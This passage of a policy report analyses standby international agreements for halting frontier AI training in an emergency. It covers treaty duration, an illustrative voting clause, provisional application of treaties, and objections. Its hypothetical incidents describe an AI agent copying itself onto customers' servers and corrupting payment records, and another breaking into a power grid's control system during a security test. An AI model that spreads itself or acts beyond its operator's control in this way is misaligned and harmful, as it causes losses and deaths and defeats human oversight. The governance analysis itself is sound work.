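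Drafters also tend to neglect how a treaty ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends that a limit on training compute last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave on four months' notice. That is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could still react if an outsider began to catch up.

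Finke also compares possible conditions for relaxing a limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the last months before it preparing to race. Proof of progress in safety research and society's defences would track the danger best, but states would find it harder to agree that they had such proof. A short emergency halt should initially run until a fixed date, and evidence of safety should decide any extension. The notice period for leaving the agreement should be longer than the halt, or a member could leave during it.

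Finally, the agreement must deal with property. A halt can let companies keep their chips and paying customers and forbid only certain uses. An owner of 100,000 H100s, worth about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price, would lose about $24 million in value over two idle weeks if the chips lasted five years. Delaying a new product could cost far more. A rule on who pays for these losses would make companies less likely to fight the halt in court.

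### An illustrative clause

The following clause is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It assumes an agreement among 20 states, including the United States and China.

1. An AI emergency exists when an AI system acting outside its operator's control has caused at least 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage within 30 days, in two or more member states.
2. Any member may report an emergency. A panel of nine experts, three named by the United States, three by China and three by the other members, decides within 48 hours whether one exists. A finding needs six votes.
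3. Twenty-four hours after a finding, each member shuts down the system concerned and stops every training run on more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in its territory, unless 15 members have voted against this.
4. The measures lapse after 14 days. Fourteen members may extend them by up to 30 days at a time.
5. Owners keep their chips. The host state compensates them for idle machines, and all members share the cost if the panel later withdraws its finding.

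Neither great power can block a finding alone, because the other's three experts and the three from elsewhere are enough to approve it. Any six of the 20 members can make sure the measures begin, since stopping them takes 15 votes.

Suppose a German company sells an AI agent that manages shipping orders. The agent starts copying itself onto customers' servers and corrupting payment records. Within five days, banks in Germany, Japan, China and the United States have lost $14 billion. The company publishes its logs at once. Japan reports an emergency at noon on Monday, all nine experts agree by Wednesday, and nobody calls for a vote. On Thursday at noon, cloud companies in all 20 states shut the agent down and developers stop their large training runs. Investigators find the fault ten days later, and the measures expire on schedule.

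The clause works here because the losses are easy to count, the cause is on record and neither great power is to blame. The three-day delay matters little for training, since a run on 100,000 H100s would add only about 10^25 operations in that time, 2 per cent of the number used to train Grok 4. But the agent could spread to thousands more servers in those three days, including private ones that no cloud company controls. A better draft would separate the two measures and require members to shut down the named system as soon as a report arrived, pending the panel's decision.

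Now suppose that power grids fail in China and Vietnam and 160 people die, most of them in hospitals. Chinese investigators say that an American company's agent broke into the grid's control system during a security test, much as agents entered outside systems in the summer of 2026. The American government replies that criminals used a copied model to cause the failures deliberately. If that is true, the system did what its operator wanted and paragraph 1 does not apply. The American government classifies the logs, which are in a data centre in Oregon. China's three experts vote yes and the three American experts vote no. Two of the other three vote yes, but the third finds the evidence too weak. Nobody disputes the number of deaths, but five votes out of nine are too few to declare an emergency.

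A sixth vote would not have solved the problem. The United States would then have had to stop most of the world's largest training runs because of a finding that its own experts rejected. No court could have made it comply, and it would probably have refused. China might have concluded that only sabotage would work.

Two changes to the clause might help. The question of control could be dropped so that harm alone could trigger the agreement, as it does under the nuclear notification convention for accidents with effects abroad. But then any large breakdown might count, even one unrelated to AI, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in July 2024. The more promising change would require states to show the panel the logs within a day, in a secure room if necessary. If a state refused, the panel would assume the disputed fact counted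 against that state. Washington might still prefer that to revealing secrets, but withholding the logs would no longer guarantee a deadlock.

### What real incidents and exercises add

Even agreement about what happened may not produce joint action. In December 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began producing thousands of sexualised images of real people an hour, including some of children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls this an easy case, since no country protects such images of children. Yet each country responded on its own timetable. Indonesia and Malaysia banned the chatbot, Britain opened an investigation, French police raided the offices of Grok's sister platform X, and Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline. xAI restricted the images only where they were illegal. The illustrative clause would not have applied, because it counts only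 deaths and money.

The article proposes a smaller arrangement that governments could set up within months. National AI safety institutes, including China's, would share data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. When one regulator reported a serious harm, the others would have to respond as far as their own laws allowed, with a minimum response that every member could manage. This arrangement would have helped with Grok, and it could later be used to send reports to a panel. Each government would keep control of its own data centres.

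Scenario exercises could expose faults in a clause before a real crisis. Chatham House recommends them and has found that its own exercises lead participants to consider the wider consequences of their choices. That supports using exercises as training, but it is little evidence that officials would obey a trigger under pressure. A more direct test would give the same disputed incident to several groups of officials. Half the groups would work under a rule that starts the halt unless members stop it, and the other half under a rule that requires members to approve the halt first. The organisers could then compare how long groups took under each rule, how often they halted training and how often the accused state refused to comply.

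### Applying a treaty before ratification

A crisis may come after governments have signed an agreement but before their parliaments have approved it. International law allows them to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally in the meantime, if the treaty provides for it or they agree to it in some other way. They could, for example, apply only the rules that set up a monitoring body. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) explains that provisional application creates a binding duty, and that a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it.

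Governments have applied treaties provisionally under pressure. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. The convention did not provide for this, but no member state objected. The EU and Britain applied their trade agreement provisionally from January to April 2021 so that it could take effect as soon as Britain left the single market. The Kigali Amendment also lets any party apply its limits early.

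The main weakness is that a state can usually leave by announcing that it will not join the treaty, in some cases with immediate effect. In the second imagined incident, the United States could have done so on the morning of the panel's vote. Drafters can reduce this risk by requiring advance notice.

Domestic law sets tighter limits. In a 2013 statement published by the United Nations, the United States said that it applies agreements provisionally only where its own law already allows it to carry them out. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate (Mulligan 2018, *International Law and Agreements*), and many agreements also need legislation from Congress before they take effect domestically. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that presidents now conclude executive agreements and non-binding instruments more often than treaties. A president could therefore sign an AI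 agreement quickly, but the signature alone would not give officials the power to stop a company's training run.

The deep-sea mining agreement of 1994 shows how such an arrangement can lapse. According to *U.S. Provisional Application of the 1994 Deep Seabed Agreement*, the United States committed by signing to apply the new rules until it joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea or decided not to. The Senate did not approve the convention, and American provisional membership of the seabed authority ended in 1998.

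This is difficult in the EU because the Union and its member states share the relevant powers. The EU can provisionally apply the parts of an agreement that fall under its own authority, such as trade in chips. Whether the parts under the member states' authority, including national security, can be applied provisionally depends on each country's rules. Austria waits for its parliament before it applies a treaty provisionally, and in Belgium a treaty has no effect in domestic law without parliamentary consent. A halt might therefore bind chip exporters across the EU on the first day but apply to data centres in some countries only weeks later.

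Brazil rejects provisional application altogether because its constitution generally requires its congress to approve binding treaties first, and Australia normally avoids it. Provisional application is therefore a stopgap. It would be safer for parliaments to ratify the standby agreement before a crisis and pass the national powers it needs, so that only the trigger remains. Chatham House recommends such domestic powers, which would start automatically under defined conditions and let governments demand data and impose temporary restrictions.

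### Objections to standby agreements

False alarms worry companies most. In the first hours, an AI failure may look like any other outage, so a panel that must decide within 48 hours will sometimes be wrong. A short halt that leaves existing services running keeps the direct cost fairly low, and compensation spreads it. Lost trust is harder to repair, since after two mistaken halts governments might ignore a correct third finding. This is a reason to set the threshold high and publish the panel's reasoning.

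A trigger based on harm also gives companies and governments a motive to hide incidents. Mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection would help, and outsiders can watch for unusual behaviour in systems that are open to the public. Deaths in two countries are difficult to hide, but hiding their cause is not difficult. Somebody could also stage an incident. Finke warns that an actor who wanted to keep limits on AI in place could deliberately cause harm with it, and a state that had fallen behind could do the same to stop the leader's training runs.

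States that expect a halt may also hoard compute beforehand. Declared chips would be of little use to them during the halt because all declared chips would be idle, but hidden chips could still be used to train models. The duty to register chips and report large cloud customers should therefore begin when the agreement is signed, not when a crisis activates it. If the emergency calls for sharing machine time, the agreement can require each member to contribute a percentage of its current capacity, so a state that has hoarded chips contributes more.

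History supports critics of emergency powers. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades. Automatic expiry is the obvious protection, but renewal can become routine. The illustrative clause could therefore require 14 votes for the first extension, 16 for the second and 18 for the third, so that a long halt would need nearly every member's support. The drawback is that, by the third extension, three members could end a halt while the danger continued. Courts should also be able to review how each government uses its powers at home.

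Finally, an AI system might do its worst damage before a panel could meet. No voting rule can solve this, so the first response has to be technical. Chatham House urges developers to build in kill switches and circuit breakers, which automatically block dangerous outputs. Operators could use these within minutes under rules that governments had agreed beforehand, and the panel would then decide whether other countries had to act and when the system could restart. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust. But controls held by the operator will not stop a government that wants to keep its own system running.
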